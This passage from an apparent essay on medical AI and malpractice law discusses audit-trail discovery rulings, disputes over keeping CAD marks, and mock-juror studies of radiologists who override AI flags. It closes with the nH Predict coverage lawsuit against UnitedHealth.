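That sanction may still arise in *Zhvanetskiy v Sorokin* (2025), a case in the Supreme Court, Kings County. An 87-year-old man with worsening back pain and weak legs received a steroid injection on 17 June 2019 and went home in a wheelchair. The next day he went to a hospital, where doctors eventually diagnosed abnormal blood vessels in his spine. In his note for the 17th, the doctor who had treated him described him as apprehensive about going to hospital immediately, but the patient testified that the doctor never advised it. The doctor signed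 the note on the evening of the 18th, after the hospital had admitted the patient, and nobody knows when he created it.

An audit trail might have shown when the note was written, but it could not have shown what the two men said to each other. The plaintiff asked the judge to punish the defendants for failing to preserve and hand over the audit trail data. She left the question for trial, where the plaintiff can raise it again.

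Some logs never contained the missing detail. *EMR and E-Discovery Part Two* (Levitt, 2017), a defence lawyer's guide for hospitals, explains that some systems may keep only the latest change, while others log every time a record is opened or edited. A bill introduced in New York, *An Act to amend the civil practice law and rules* (New York State Assembly, 2025), would penalise the intentional destruction of certain medical records and require disclosure of metadata, audit trails and log-in information. The disclosure requirement could remove much of the argument over thresholds.

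### Data in a supplier's hands

A doctor being sued may not have the log. In *Peck v Chung* (2026), a case in the Supreme Court, New York County, the plaintiffs wanted logs from 2014 to 2023 for the records that Dr Susie Chung kept in CureMD's software. Her lawyers produced 310 PDF pages, of which 192 were apparently computer code or random characters. Some timestamps were missing or replaced by "NULL".

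The plaintiffs' expert compared two of the logs and found that one included two new diagnoses and 153 updates from the first half of June 2023 that the other omitted. She concluded that somebody had deliberately manipulated or mishandled the files. The defence said a paralegal had converted all three files to PDF because she had no program that could open one of them. The defence lawyer maintained that CureMD had sent the material without the missing timestamps.

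Justice Kelley accepted that Chung's side had nothing further to produce. Under her licence, Chung owned the health information she entered, but CureMD owned the files and data its programs provided, and her own attempts to get the logs had failed. Kelley ordered Chung's lawyers to forward the files in their original formats and Chung to help the plaintiffs get the rest from CureMD.

The judge had already signed a subpoena requiring CureMD to supply, at the plaintiffs' expense, exact times, user identities, revision histories and the entries behind the 153 updates. The plaintiffs' expert could not inspect CureMD's computers because nobody had served the company with the papers needed to bring it before the court on these motions. The judge allowed the plaintiffs to apply again.

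A sepsis model that runs on its supplier's servers could put a family in the same position. The outcome might depend on the contract, since many courts hold that a party controls a record if it has a legal right to obtain it. A hospital that negotiates the right to export the model's scores can therefore use them in its defense, but can no longer refer the plaintiff to the supplier for them. *Peck* is one trial judge's decision, and the court did not select it for official publication.

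### Inspection without a test patient

Nicole Borum was 23 when she died by suicide, three weeks after her doctor had doubled her antidepressant prescription and scheduled her next visit for a year later. The drug carried a warning about suicide risk in young adults, and her estate claimed that the defendants had failed to monitor her closely. In *Borum v. Smith et al* (2017), in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky, the estate's lawyers wanted to inspect her record on the computers of Deaconess, a health system that used software from Epic. They also wanted to create a "test" patient to explore what the software did.

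The magistrate judge allowed the inspection, according to the law firm Bricker Graydon's summary, *Kentucky court allows on-site inspection of electronic medical records in malpractice case*. The judge rejected Deaconess's objections, which were based on Epic's licence, copyright law and HIPAA. Deaconess claimed that it could not make an exact electronic copy, so the judge ordered a printout of the entire audit trail instead. But the judge did not allow the test patient, reasoning that discovery is for learning existing facts and an invented patient would create new ones. The judge also did not require Deaconess to make the live system available during the doctor's deposition.

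Bricker Graydon found it unclear why the estate needed an inspection if it was getting the whole audit trail. One possible reason is that an audit trail lists events but usually doesn't record what was on the screen. It may show that a doctor opened the prescribing page at 10:14, but not whether a suicide warning appeared in red at the top or behind a tab.

An inspection shows the layout but may miss warnings that appear only while a doctor is entering an order, because they do not reappear when a lawyer opens the finished record. To see such a warning, someone has to prescribe the drug again to a patient of the same age. The obvious way to do this without touching a real chart is to create a test patient.

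The refusal still has some merit. Suppliers update their software, and jurors might assume that a demonstration on the current version shows what the doctor saw. The danger is greater with a machine-learning model, where vital signs that produced a sepsis score of 58 on the night might produce 41 in this year's release.

A test on the version in use at the time, with the same inputs and settings, would be much less open to that criticism. The federal rule on producing documents allows a party to "test" electronic information as well as inspect it, and other judges are free to depart from a magistrate judge's order. A plaintiff can also ask for things that already exist, such as the settings and release notes from that date, training screenshots and any archived copy of the model. The plaintiff's expert might be able to run an archived copy, but if the supplier kept only the current version,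 neither side can reproduce the score, and the stored value is the best evidence left.

### Requests for AI outputs and override logs

None of these rulings directly concerns an AI override log or any AI output, so a lawyer seeking either has to argue by analogy. In the case of the woman with sepsis, the lawyer might make the following requests.

| What the family wants | Who probably has it | Likely objection | Nearest ruling |
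|---|---|---|---|
| Times at which the doctor opened the patient list | Hospital | The chart is complete and unaltered | *Vargas v. Lee*: relevance to the care was one of the grounds for production |
| All 80 sepsis scores | Hospital or supplier | The hospital does not control them | *Peck v Chung*: subpoena the supplier |
| Model version and cut-off that night | Supplier, perhaps the hospital | Trade secret | *Borum v. Smith*: a bare claim of harm from competitors is not enough |
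| The doctor's comment in a feedback box | The team that maintains the model | Quality-review privilege | None of these |
| A rerun of the case on a test patient | Nobody yet | It would create new facts | *Borum v. Smith*: refused |

The wording of the New York tests matters for the first request. A hospital that never put sepsis scores in its chart can truthfully deny that it removed or altered them. A family relying on the "legitimate questions" test in *Harms v Lewis* may then have little support for its request, unless the judge treats leaving the scores out as withholding part of the record. Under *Vargas*, the family could argue that the log bears on when the doctor could have known about the infection, an argument that *Harms* does not rule out.

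The family may not know that a score existed, and courts can refuse vague demands. Horty Springer's *Bentley v. Highlands Hosp. Corp* (2016) summarises a case in which the court refused a patient's request for a hospital's policies on electronic health records because none of her allegations related to them. A lawyer who suspects AI played a part would do well to ask the night doctor, under oath, which tools displayed a risk estimate, and then amend the complaint if necessary.

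A supplier probably has a stronger trade secret claim for its model, including the code and training data, than for one patient's scores shown on a ward screen. *Borum v. Smith*, a K&L Gates case note, concludes from the Kentucky dispute that merely predicting an advantage for competitors does not establish a trade secret. Even when a trade secret is real, judges can let the lawyers and experts see it under a protective order that forbids them to share it.

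Federal privilege protects certain material that a provider prepares for a patient safety organisation, a body that collects and analyses reports of errors, but not the medical record or other original records. New York separately protects the records of hospital quality reviews. A monthly report on doctors' override rates, written for a review committee, could well be privileged, but the log entries used to calculate those rates should remain available from their original source. In *Laitmon v. Amsterdam Nursing Home Corporation* (2025), a New York judge ordered production of audit trails and described them as "not duplicative and otherwise privileged", which in context presumably means not privileged.

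A doctor's feedback on a model is harder to classify. If she uses a feedback box to explain why she discounted a sepsis score, the hospital can argue that she was helping to improve the software, and the family can reply that she was explaining a decision about a patient. The classification may depend largely on why the hospital created the box and where the comment goes. If the doctor also wrote her reason in the chart, both sides can use the chart entry without resolving the dispute about the box.

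### What a timestamp leaves out

Defence lawyers complain that audit trails distract jurors from the medicine. Newton (2022), general counsel of the malpractice insurer Curi, writes in *Audit Trails Are Watching You* that plaintiffs' lawyers increasingly use the logs to attack a doctor's character. In his hypothetical case, a teenager with hip pain visits an emergency department four times before doctors find a deep abscess. The first doctor then adds the abscess to her original note as a possible diagnosis, without marking the addition as late. The audit trail reveals the edit and the jury finds for the patient, although the doctors might have won by showing how unlikely the diagnosis was.

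The case is a poor example of a misleading log, because the log was right. The later doctors did not ignore the first doctor's suspicion of an abscess, since the entry wasn't in the record when they treated the girl.

Timestamps are easy to misread because they record when a file was open but not whether anyone was reading it. A log might show that a ward doctor opened a patient's sepsis score at 03:12 and closed it at 03:18. The family's lawyer could tell the jury that she studied a dangerous score for six minutes and did nothing, even if a nurse had called her to another bed at 03:13 and the score had stayed open on an unattended screen.

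Newton makes the same unsupported inference in the doctor's favour. In his second hypothetical case, a patient with sickle cell anaemia dies after receiving morphine, and the log shows that the doctor had spent more than six minutes in the patient's records before ordering it. Newton treats this as proof that she had considered the patient's earlier bad reactions to similar drugs. The log proves only that someone using her login had the records open. That makes it more likely that she read them, but jurors should treat such evidence with the same caution whether it helps or hurts the doctor.

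A missing entry is also ambiguous. Levitt warns that lawyers may use one to argue that a doctor never looked at the chart. But she may have heard the result by telephone or read it over a colleague's shoulder. If colleagues share logins, which Newton tells doctors never to allow, the log may also credit one person with another's work. In the New York case *Gilbert v. Highland Hospital* (2016), the plaintiff sought an audit trail specifically to quantify how involved the attending emergency physician had been in a patient's care.

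Levitt advises doctors and their lawyers to review the available metadata before the doctor testifies, so that she doesn't contradict it. This is sensible preparation, but a doctor who learns from the metadata that she opened the score at 03:12 may come to believe she remembers reading it. Her testimony is then no longer an independent check on the log.

Other records would be more useful in the 03:12 example. If the doctor entered an order for the second patient at 03:14, the log of that patient's chart would show that she was busy elsewhere. The family's lawyer is unlikely to ask for another patient's chart, and privacy law restricts what the hospital can release from it. The hospital's own lawyers would have to think of checking this log before anyone deletes it.

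## Computer marks on scans and how mock jurors judge radiologists

Radiologists argued over which computer outputs to keep long before hospital wards had sepsis scores. Breast cancer screening clinics used computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marked suspicious spots on mammograms. The radiologist then decided whether any mark justified calling the woman back for more tests. Most marks did not, because CAD raised many false alarms. Many clinics discarded the marks once the radiologist had signed the report.

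An engineer at R2 Technology, a company that sold CAD, believed that more than 8 million CAD readings had not been kept, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnie (2005). The health care lawyer Thomas Greeson saw no legal duty to keep them and a good reason not to, because the same film could go through the same software several times and receive a particular mark only once. A radiologist who had kept that one printout could never prove that the mark was a fluke. However, if nobody can reproduce the marks, the printout is the only evidence of what she saw.

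Matthew Freedman, a radiologist who had testified as an expert witness, told clinics to keep the marks. A saved printout might show that CAD had also missed the cancer and had marked some other part of the breast. He thought that even a radiologist who had rejected a correct mark would do better defending that mistake than explaining why the data were gone. He also wanted each clinic to write a policy and follow it consistently, because saving only some marks would look bad in court. Richard Anderson, who ran the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, thought that a saved mark could help or harm a radiologist and left the choice to his policyholders.

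The defence used CAD in an Ohio case, *Gray v. Fairview General Hospital*, in which the plaintiffs accused radiologists of overlooking a cancer on a mammogram. A defence expert ran CAD on the film for the trial, and the software did not mark the cancerous area. The jury found for the defence, though nobody knows how much the CAD result influenced it. In 2004 an appeals court ruled that neither the CAD analysis nor the expert's explanation of it was hearsay. The Ohio courts thus accepted a computer reading made for the trial, whereas the judge in *Borum v. Smith* would not let a plaintiff create a test patient.

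### The dispute between Siegel and Berlin

Ridley (2015), in *Tackling medicolegal concerns in PACS*, reports a talk by Eliot Siegel, a radiologist at the University of Maryland. Siegel and his colleague Jonathan Mezrich had surveyed radiologists online in 2013 and received 47 responses. 23% generally archived CAD marks with the images, 4% sometimes did and 72% rarely or never did. 81% said they worried that archived marks might lead to more lawsuits or greater liability. With so few respondents, the survey gives only a rough idea of practice at the time. It also doesn't establish that fear of lawsuits was why most of them rarely or never archived the marks.

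In the same survey, 89% always used CAD to read screening mammograms, but 49% rarely or never relied on it for an accurate diagnosis. Siegel suspected that money partly explained the mismatch, since clinics in many places received about $12 per study for using CAD. Someone who later sees an archived mark might therefore wrongly assume that the radiologist had weighed it seriously.

Siegel and Mezrich still wanted clinics to keep the marks. They argued that anything a radiologist uses to reach a diagnosis belongs in the patient's record, and that a clinic would struggle to explain in court why it had thrown it away. They added that at the next mammogram, a radiologist could recheck the spots CAD had marked, and that future software could use the old marks as a baseline. Siegel also advised clinics to save the software version, because a later version might find something the current one missed.

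Leonard Berlin, a radiologist who often wrote about the law, disagreed in a letter to the journal that had published their article. He compared a CAD mark to an informal conversation with a colleague, which helps the radiologist but does not become a medical record. On that view, the law on spoliation (the destruction of evidence) did not cover CAD marks, and Berlin suggested discarding them. He also found it inconceivable that a judge would let anyone use future CAD software to rediagnose an old mammogram. The Ohio case casts some doubt on that prediction, although there the defence had run CAD for the trial.

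Siegel and Mezrich replied that radiologists do not bill for informal chats but do bill for CAD. This answers Berlin's comparison well, because a clinic that charges for a second opinion can hardly claim afterwards that it was too casual to write down. Berlin made a stronger point when he noted that neither the American College of Radiology nor the Society of Breast Imaging had made any recommendation. Siegel and Mezrich asked the College to consider making one.

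### What departments keep now

Radiology departments now use AI for many kinds of scan, and their practices still differ. Parikh and Lexa (2026), in *Radiologist burnout*, write that some institutions keep permanent records of AI findings on the images in their PACS, the system used to store and view scans. Some radiologists who disagree with a finding now add a sentence to the report explaining why. Parikh and Lexa do not estimate how common either practice is.

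Such a sentence might read, "AI flag in left temporal lobe is an old calcification, unchanged since 2023." It takes a few seconds to dictate and lets the next doctor check the reason against the earlier scan. But Parikh and Lexa consider this low-value work that slows radiologists down and makes them resentful. Their objection is reasonable for a program that raises a dozen false alarms a day. As with the drug alerts, this practice records reasons for overriding the AI but not for agreeing with it.

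Some departments may soon collect disagreements more systematically. At the European Congress of Radiology in March 2026, Sergey Morozov described a pilot project to let radiologists reject an AI finding from within PACS (Carey, 2026, *ECR*). He stressed that somebody would have to check the rejections. Some audience members worried that a recorded disagreement could be used against them. Hugh Harvey, a radiologist and consultant on medical AI, answered that trends matter more than single cases. If every radiologist in a department keeps disagreeing with the software, he said, the software is probably at fault, but if only one does, the problem may be that radiologist.

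Harvey's answer is right for a department that wants to monitor its software, but it doesn't remove the worry, because a malpractice suit is about a single case. He also estimated that radiologists who use AI may see discrepancies in up to 5% to 10% of their reports, and that very few of these reach the public safety data. The figure is his impression, but if it is roughly correct, the published data make the software look much safer than it is. They would be even more misleading if radiologists were afraid to press "reject".

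Radiologists' fear of liability may fade with experience. In *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, an evaluation of a program that prioritises chest X-rays in Britain's National Health Service, radiologists named liability as their main ethical and legal concern before the program arrived. Some were at first wary of disagreeing with it. They soon became comfortable overriding it and expected no more liability problems than before, partly because they could see the patient's history and earlier images, which the software could not. The evaluation did not test whether courts would treat them as they expected.

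### Five versions of two lawsuits

Berlin warned in 2005 that if CAD marked the place where a cancer later developed, jurors would assume that the radiologist had made an error of judgment. Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues tested a modern version of that claim in an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They recruited ordinary adults online to act as jurors and gave each a short written account of a lawsuit against a radiologist. In one account, the radiologist missed a brain bleed on a CT scan and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, the radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died.

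The researchers randomly assigned each case's participants to one of five versions. One version had no AI. In two others, the AI also missed the abnormality, and in the remaining two, it found it. In one version of each pair, participants also learned how often the AI was wrong. All participants then answered whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, and the researchers counted "no" as siding with the plaintiff. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports the results.

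| Version | Sided with the plaintiff: brain bleed (652 people) | Sided with the plaintiff: lung cancer (682 people) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, error rate given | 34% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, error rate given | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The share of mock jurors who sided with the plaintiff was 16.6 percentage points higher when the AI had found the bleed than when there was no AI (p = 0.01). The share was 6.3 points lower when the AI had also missed the bleed, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.33). In the cancer case, too, jurors sided with the plaintiff more often when the AI had found the abnormality, but not clearly less often when it had missed it.

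The error rates came in two forms. Participants who read that the AI had found the abnormality were told its false discovery rate, the share of flagged scans that turn out to be normal, which was 50%. Those who read that the AI had missed it were told its false omission rate, the share of unflagged scans that do contain the abnormality, which was 1%:

- false discovery rate = false alarms ÷ all flagged scans
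- false omission rate = missed abnormalities ÷ all unflagged scans

In the bleed case, telling participants the AI's false discovery rate lowered the plaintiff's share from 72.9% to 48.8%, which was not significantly different from the share with no AI. Telling them the false omission rate lowered it from 50% to 34%. In the cancer case, the drops were only about 6 and 7 points, respectively. With about 136 people in each group, differences of that size could easily arise by chance. The researchers suggest that the results may differ between the cases because participants saw one illness and its outcome as more severe than the other.

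In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein attributes the error-rate effect to people's tendency to think of AI as magic that gets everything right. Once they learn that it makes mistakes, they have more sympathy for a radiologist who contradicts it. This explanation fits the 50% figure well but the 1% figure less well, since an AI that misses so little sounds very good. Participants may instead have reasoned that if such an accurate program had also cleared the scan, the bleed must have been hard to see.

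Bernstein calls the extra blame an "AI penalty", but some of it may be reasonable. A radiologist who knows of a flag has more reason to look closely at the marked area than a colleague with no AI. A correct flag also suggests that the bleed was visible. Jurors go wrong if they assume the flag is almost certainly right, which may be why so many of them judged differently when given the 50% figure.

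### Doctors who reject advice about treatment

Related experiments concern treatment advice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), 2,000 US adults judged a physician who accepted or rejected an AI's advice and whose patient was then harmed. The AI recommended either standard or unusual care.

*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults and extended it to Germany. Because German judges rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, the German sample included 248 physicians as well as 1,358 other adults. In the vignette, a standard or nonstandard dose of chemotherapy harms a woman with ovarian cancer. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

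The effect of the override is easiest to see when the US ratings are grouped by the dose the patient actually received:

| Dose given | AI had recommended it | Doctor overrode the AI to give it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Participants rated a doctor 0.42 points lower for overriding the AI, whichever dose she gave. Tacconelli and colleagues instead group the ratings by what the AI advised, and find that participants judged a doctor who accepted nonstandard advice about as reasonable as one who rejected it. The two results are consistent because a doctor who accepts nonstandard advice is rated higher for following the AI but lower for departing from standard care.

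The German physicians were more lenient overall, but they also rated a doctor who rejected standard advice lower (5.31) than one who accepted it (6.03). Medical training therefore did not remove the effect. The penalty is modest, however. Even the lowest US average, 4.74, is above the midpoint of the scale, so the typical participant did not find any of the four decisions clearly unreasonable.

### A reading before the flag

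Bernstein and colleagues next tested whether a radiologist's way of working changes how people judge the same mistake. In their second study, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, 282 participants read about the missed brain bleed. In both versions, the AI correctly flagged the scan and the radiologist overrode the AI. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, with the flag visible. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI, then again after seeing the flag, and reached the same wrong conclusion both times.

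AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) who read about the single reading sided with the plaintiff, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) who read about the double reading. The first group was about 41% more likely to do so, a difference that Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* overstates as "almost 50%". The share for the double reading was close to the 56.3% that the first study found with no AI, but those two figures come from separate groups of participants.

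Carey, in *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, interprets the result as a penalty for doctors who seemed to rubber-stamp the AI, which cannot be right because both radiologists had rejected its finding. Participants may have suspected that the radiologist who looked once had dismissed the flag too quickly. They may also have given the one who looked twice credit for working harder. The study can't separate these explanations, because the second radiologist both read the scan twice and formed a view before she saw the flag. A third version, with two readings after the flag, would help show whether the number of readings or their order matters.

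The order also affects the file. If the radiologist enters her view before the software reveals its result, the file will contain that initial view. Her lawyer could then show that the AI did not sway her, but a plaintiff could show that she had spotted the bleed unaided and then changed her mind because the AI found nothing. Bernstein says in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that AI mistakes can lead radiologists into errors they would not have made alone.

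Carey describes an arrangement of this kind in use at vRad, whose radiologists read scans remotely. vRad runs its AI only after the radiologist has signed the report, so that the result cannot bias her. A language model helps determine whether the report mentions the critical finding. If the report and the AI's result differ, a second radiologist looks at the case and can send it back to the first, who decides whether to amend the report. The signed report preserves the first radiologist's unaided view, and any amendment shows that she changed her mind. However, a radiologist who refuses to amend her report after both the AI and a colleague have found a bleed would leave a much more damaging file than one who had rejected only the AI's finding.

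Reading twice takes more time, and Bernstein leaves it to each practice to weigh that against lower liability. The old CAD systems involved the same trade-off, since the US Food and Drug Administration had approved them as a second opinion on the radiologist's own reading.

### A thousand scans and two misses

Each of these vignettes concerns one patient, but a radiologist's handling of AI flags looks very different over a year. Suppose she reads 1,000 emergency head scans, 20 of which show a bleed. The AI flags 18 of the bleeds and also 98 of the 980 scans with no bleed, which makes 116 flags. She accepts 16 flags, all of them correct, and rejects the other 100, of which 98 are false alarms and 2 are bleeds.

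She was right in 98 of her 100 overrides, but a court sees only the two she got wrong. In both cases, the file shows that the AI flagged the scan correctly, she rejected the flag, and the patient has brain damage. The other 98 patients have no reason to sue, and most will never learn that the AI flagged their scans.

Most of the flags were wrong, so if someone had rejected 100 of the 116 at random, about 84 of those rejections would have been correct and the other 15 or 16 would have been missed bleeds. The radiologist's rejections were correct 98% of the time and she missed 2 bleeds, so she was clearly telling true flags from false ones.

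A radiologist who accepted every flag would have caught both of those bleeds but also reported 98 that did not exist. Some of the patients with false reports might have been having a stroke caused by a clot. Doctors rule out bleeding before they give a clot-dissolving drug, so a false report of a bleed could delay or prevent treatment. The first radiologist avoided 49 false reports for each bleed she missed. Whether that was a good tradeoff depends on how much harm each kind of error does, and a hospital might reasonably want her to seek a second opinion on more of the flags she doubts.

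Fear of a lawsuit would push a radiologist towards accepting all of the computer's marks. Baird, quoted by Penn State, argues that the consequences of disagreeing with AI and being wrong are now too severe, and that patients suffer anxiety and unnecessary tests as a result. A later section covers experiments on recorded advice, which bear on whether recording a radiologist's decisions would make her more cautious.

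The software's error rates would help a court here if jurors understood them. In the example, 98 of the 116 flagged scans had no bleed, a false discovery rate of 84%, so a flag means roughly a one-in-six chance of a bleed. Of the 884 unflagged scans, 2 had a bleed, a false omission rate of 0.2%. A low false omission rate is weak evidence of good software when bleeds are rare. Only 20 of the 1,000 patients had one, so even a program that never flagged anything would have a rate of just 2%. The 1% that Bernstein and colleagues gave their participants may likewise have reflected the rarity of bleeds more than the quality of the software.

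To calculate any of this, the hospital has to keep the flags on all 1,000 scans and match them with what each patient turned out to have. If it deletes AI results after 90 days unless it expects a lawsuit, it may be left with only the two files that show her mistakes. Even a full log would leave doubts about the 98 correct overrides, since a patient who went home and recovered may have had a small bleed that nobody found. The plaintiff's lawyer could also fairly object that a good average doesn't prove she read this particular scan with care.

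### Judging the decision by its result

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the person knew when making it. In a 1988 study, the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey had people rate decisions such as a physician's choice to perform a risky operation. Participants rated the decision lower if the patient died than if he survived, although they had the same information about the odds in both versions.

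Suppose two of the radiologist's 100 rejected flags marked almost identical faint, bright patches near the edge of the brain. She spent the same time on each and judged both harmless. One was a calcification and the other a bleed. Someone who knows the results will be tempted to call the first judgment skilful and the second careless. Hindsight bias strengthens that temptation, because a faint patch looks obvious to an expert who knows where the bleed was.

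The usual objection is that outcomes are evidence. If a reader knows little about how carefully the radiologist worked, a miss should lower the reader's opinion of her somewhat, because careless radiologists miss more bleeds than careful ones. A court can't ignore the bad outcome altogether either, because the law requires an injury before anyone can claim compensation. But the court decides separately whether the doctor took reasonable care, and the outcome should matter less to that decision when the record contains more detail about the doctor's reasoning. If the radiologist had dictated "bright patch, same on last year's scan" before anyone knew the result, an expert could check the older scan and judge her reason directly.

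The mock-juror experiments do not measure outcome bias because every participant read about a patient who had come to harm. Tacconelli and colleagues deliberately held the harm constant. The AI penalty is therefore in addition to any blame for the bad outcome itself. To measure both, researchers would have to include a case in which the radiologist rejected a flag that turned out to be a false alarm, and ask participants to rate the radiologist's care outside a lawsuit.

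### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over what happened. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash, and the operator protects the technology and the organisations behind it by absorbing the blame. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447, after which the operators and pilots were blamed for much of what happened.

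Contracts can produce the same effect in medicine. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an Alabama lawsuit over a death that involved a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The software developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to protect physicians who use AI as intended. It also wants hospitals, insurers and vendors to bear responsibility when they require doctors to use a product that causes harm. One of its examples is an AI that makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results which the physician may have no way to check. The association represents doctors and has an interest in the outcome, but that example is close to what Elish had in mind.

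There is some evidence that the public also holds doctors most responsible. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) cites Johns Hopkins researchers who noted that people consistently viewed physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. The researchers argue that responsibility "unduly shifts to the human operator" because people believe the operator controls how the technology is used.

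The radiologist who rejects a correct flag fits the idea less well. The AI worked, she had the scan in front of her, and nothing in the vignette prevented her from looking again or asking a colleague, so blaming her does not make her a scapegoat for the software. The idea would fit better if the hospital had given her forty seconds per scan and a program whose flags were wrong 84% of the time. The patient's file would then record her name beside the rejected flag but not the staffing decision or the false alarms, and an investigator who relied on that file alone would see nobody else to blame.

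Moving liability away from doctors has its own risks. A radiologist who could not be sued for following the AI would have less reason to check it. A vendor that had to pay for every missed bleed could protect itself by making its software flag more scans, giving radiologists even more false alarms. Sharing liability would reduce both risks, but a court could divide it sensibly only if the records covered the vendor's and the hospital's choices as well as the doctor's.

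Bernstein's experiments neither confirm nor refute Elish's idea, because participants judged only whether the radiologist had met the duty of care and could not assign part of the blame to the vendor or the hospital.

### From vignettes to verdicts

Vignette experiments can isolate the effect of one detail because everything else in the story stays the same. But participants read a short account alone, so they miss most of what happens in a trial, including cross-examination, opposing experts and debate with other jurors. Penn State notes that most malpractice cases settle out of court, though lawyers may still use such results to estimate what a jury would do and how much to offer.

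The differences between versions are probably more reliable than the percentages. The result doesn't show that 72.9% of real juries would find against a radiologist who had rejected a correct flag, especially since a jury reaches its verdict as a group. The differences could also shrink at trial. A competent defence lawyer would call an expert to explain how often the software raises false alarms, so the versions that included error rates may be closer to a real case. Brian Sheppard, a law professor who worked on both studies, expects error rates to matter in court, according to AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026). The plaintiff's expert could dispute those rates, which nobody did in the vignettes.

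Each experiment also covers very few situations. Tacconelli and colleagues used a single cancer case and acknowledge that people may judge differently when the stakes or the time pressure change. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, a study of AI in legal decisions, all the scenarios ended badly, and participants might have assigned responsibility differently after a good or mixed result. The scenarios also simultaneously varied what the AI did, how much authority the human had and when the human could intervene, so the study cannot establish which of these mattered.

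For clinics deciding whether to keep AI results, the most important gap in this research is that participants always knew what the AI had found. In a real lawsuit, the plaintiff would first have to obtain that result from the hospital, which might have deleted it. The first study suggests that a saved flag hurts the defense of a radiologist who wrongly rejected it, and that evidence of the software's error rate can offset much of that effect. The study did not test what happens when the clinic has deleted the AI result. Freedman predicted that jurors would then suspect the radiologist of hiding something, while Berlin saw no obligation to keep the marks. Adding a sixth group, told that the AI had read the scan but that the clinic had deleted its result, would test Freedman's prediction.

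## UnitedHealth's nH Predict and denied nursing care

In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, patients and the families of patients who have died claim that UnitedHealth, a large US health insurer, let software called nH Predict decide when to stop paying for care after a hospital stay. They are trying to prove this about thousands of people, whereas a malpractice plaintiff tries to prove that a doctor treated one patient carelessly. UnitedHealth denies the claim, and no court has ruled on who is right.

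All the patients had Medicare Advantage plans, in which a private insurer provides the benefits of Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. Medicare covers a stay in a skilled nursing facility only while the patient needs daily skilled nursing or rehabilitation that she can't practically get elsewhere. So somebody has to decide during the stay when that need has ended.

### How a prediction can affect cover

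nH Predict compares a patient with similar past patients. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), it estimates how long she will stay, how much therapy she will have, how much function she may regain and what help she will need at home. The tool belongs to naviHealth, which began reviewing such stays for UnitedHealth's plans in July 2019. UnitedHealth bought the company in 2020 and renamed it Home & Community Care in 2024, as Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* notes.

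An invented case illustrates UnitedHealth's account of the process. A 79-year-old woman enters a nursing facility after breaking her hip, and nH Predict estimates a stay of 17 days. A care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, uses the estimate to schedule a review for day 15, when she collects the facility's notes. The coordinator can approve more days but can't deny them. She doubts that the patient still qualifies, so she refers the case to a medical director, one of about 122 physicians who can end coverage. He decides that the patient no longer needs daily skilled care, and her coverage stops on day 17.

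The prediction may have mattered here even if the director never saw it. If the estimate had been 24 days, the coordinator might have scheduled the review for day 22, and no director would have considered ending cover on day 15. Even if UnitedHealth is right that only physicians deny care, the prediction could still have shortened this patient's cover by a week. The company adds that coordinators set review dates by their own clinical judgment. Expected recovery is a sensible basis for choosing them.

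Someone who later reads the woman's file may have trouble finding the estimate of 17 days.

| Document or screen | Does the prediction appear there? |
|---|---|
| nH Predict Outcome Report | Yes |
| Schedule of reviews | Indirectly, if the coordinator based the date on it |
| Coordinator's case notes | Not established |
| Medical director's screen | Not established; UnitedHealth says directors do not rely on the prediction |
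| Notice that cover is ending | The standard federal form has no field for it |
| Detailed explanation, given only to patients who appeal | The standard federal form has no field for it |

The entry for the director's screen matters most, because a director who has seen "17 days" would struggle to prove that he ignored it. He would have a simple defence if his screen never displayed the number. The notices give the patient the date her cover ends but would not mention that software had predicted roughly that date two weeks earlier.

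### What the plaintiffs allege

The plaintiffs sued in November 2023. Their lawyers argue in *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (Riebel, Asp and colleagues, 2026) that UnitedHealth calls the tool's outputs recommendations but disciplines or dismisses employees who depart from them. They also allege that the company evaluates coordinators on how closely they follow the tool.

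In November 2023 the news site STAT, citing internal documents, reported that managers had set a target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length. No court has made a finding about that target. On a predicted stay of 17 days, 1% is about four hours, so the target would make sense only as an average over many patients. Ten patients with that prediction would have a combined 170 predicted days and a margin of 1.7 days. If one caught an infection and stayed five days longer than predicted, the other nine would have to leave at least a combined 3.3 days early to meet the target.

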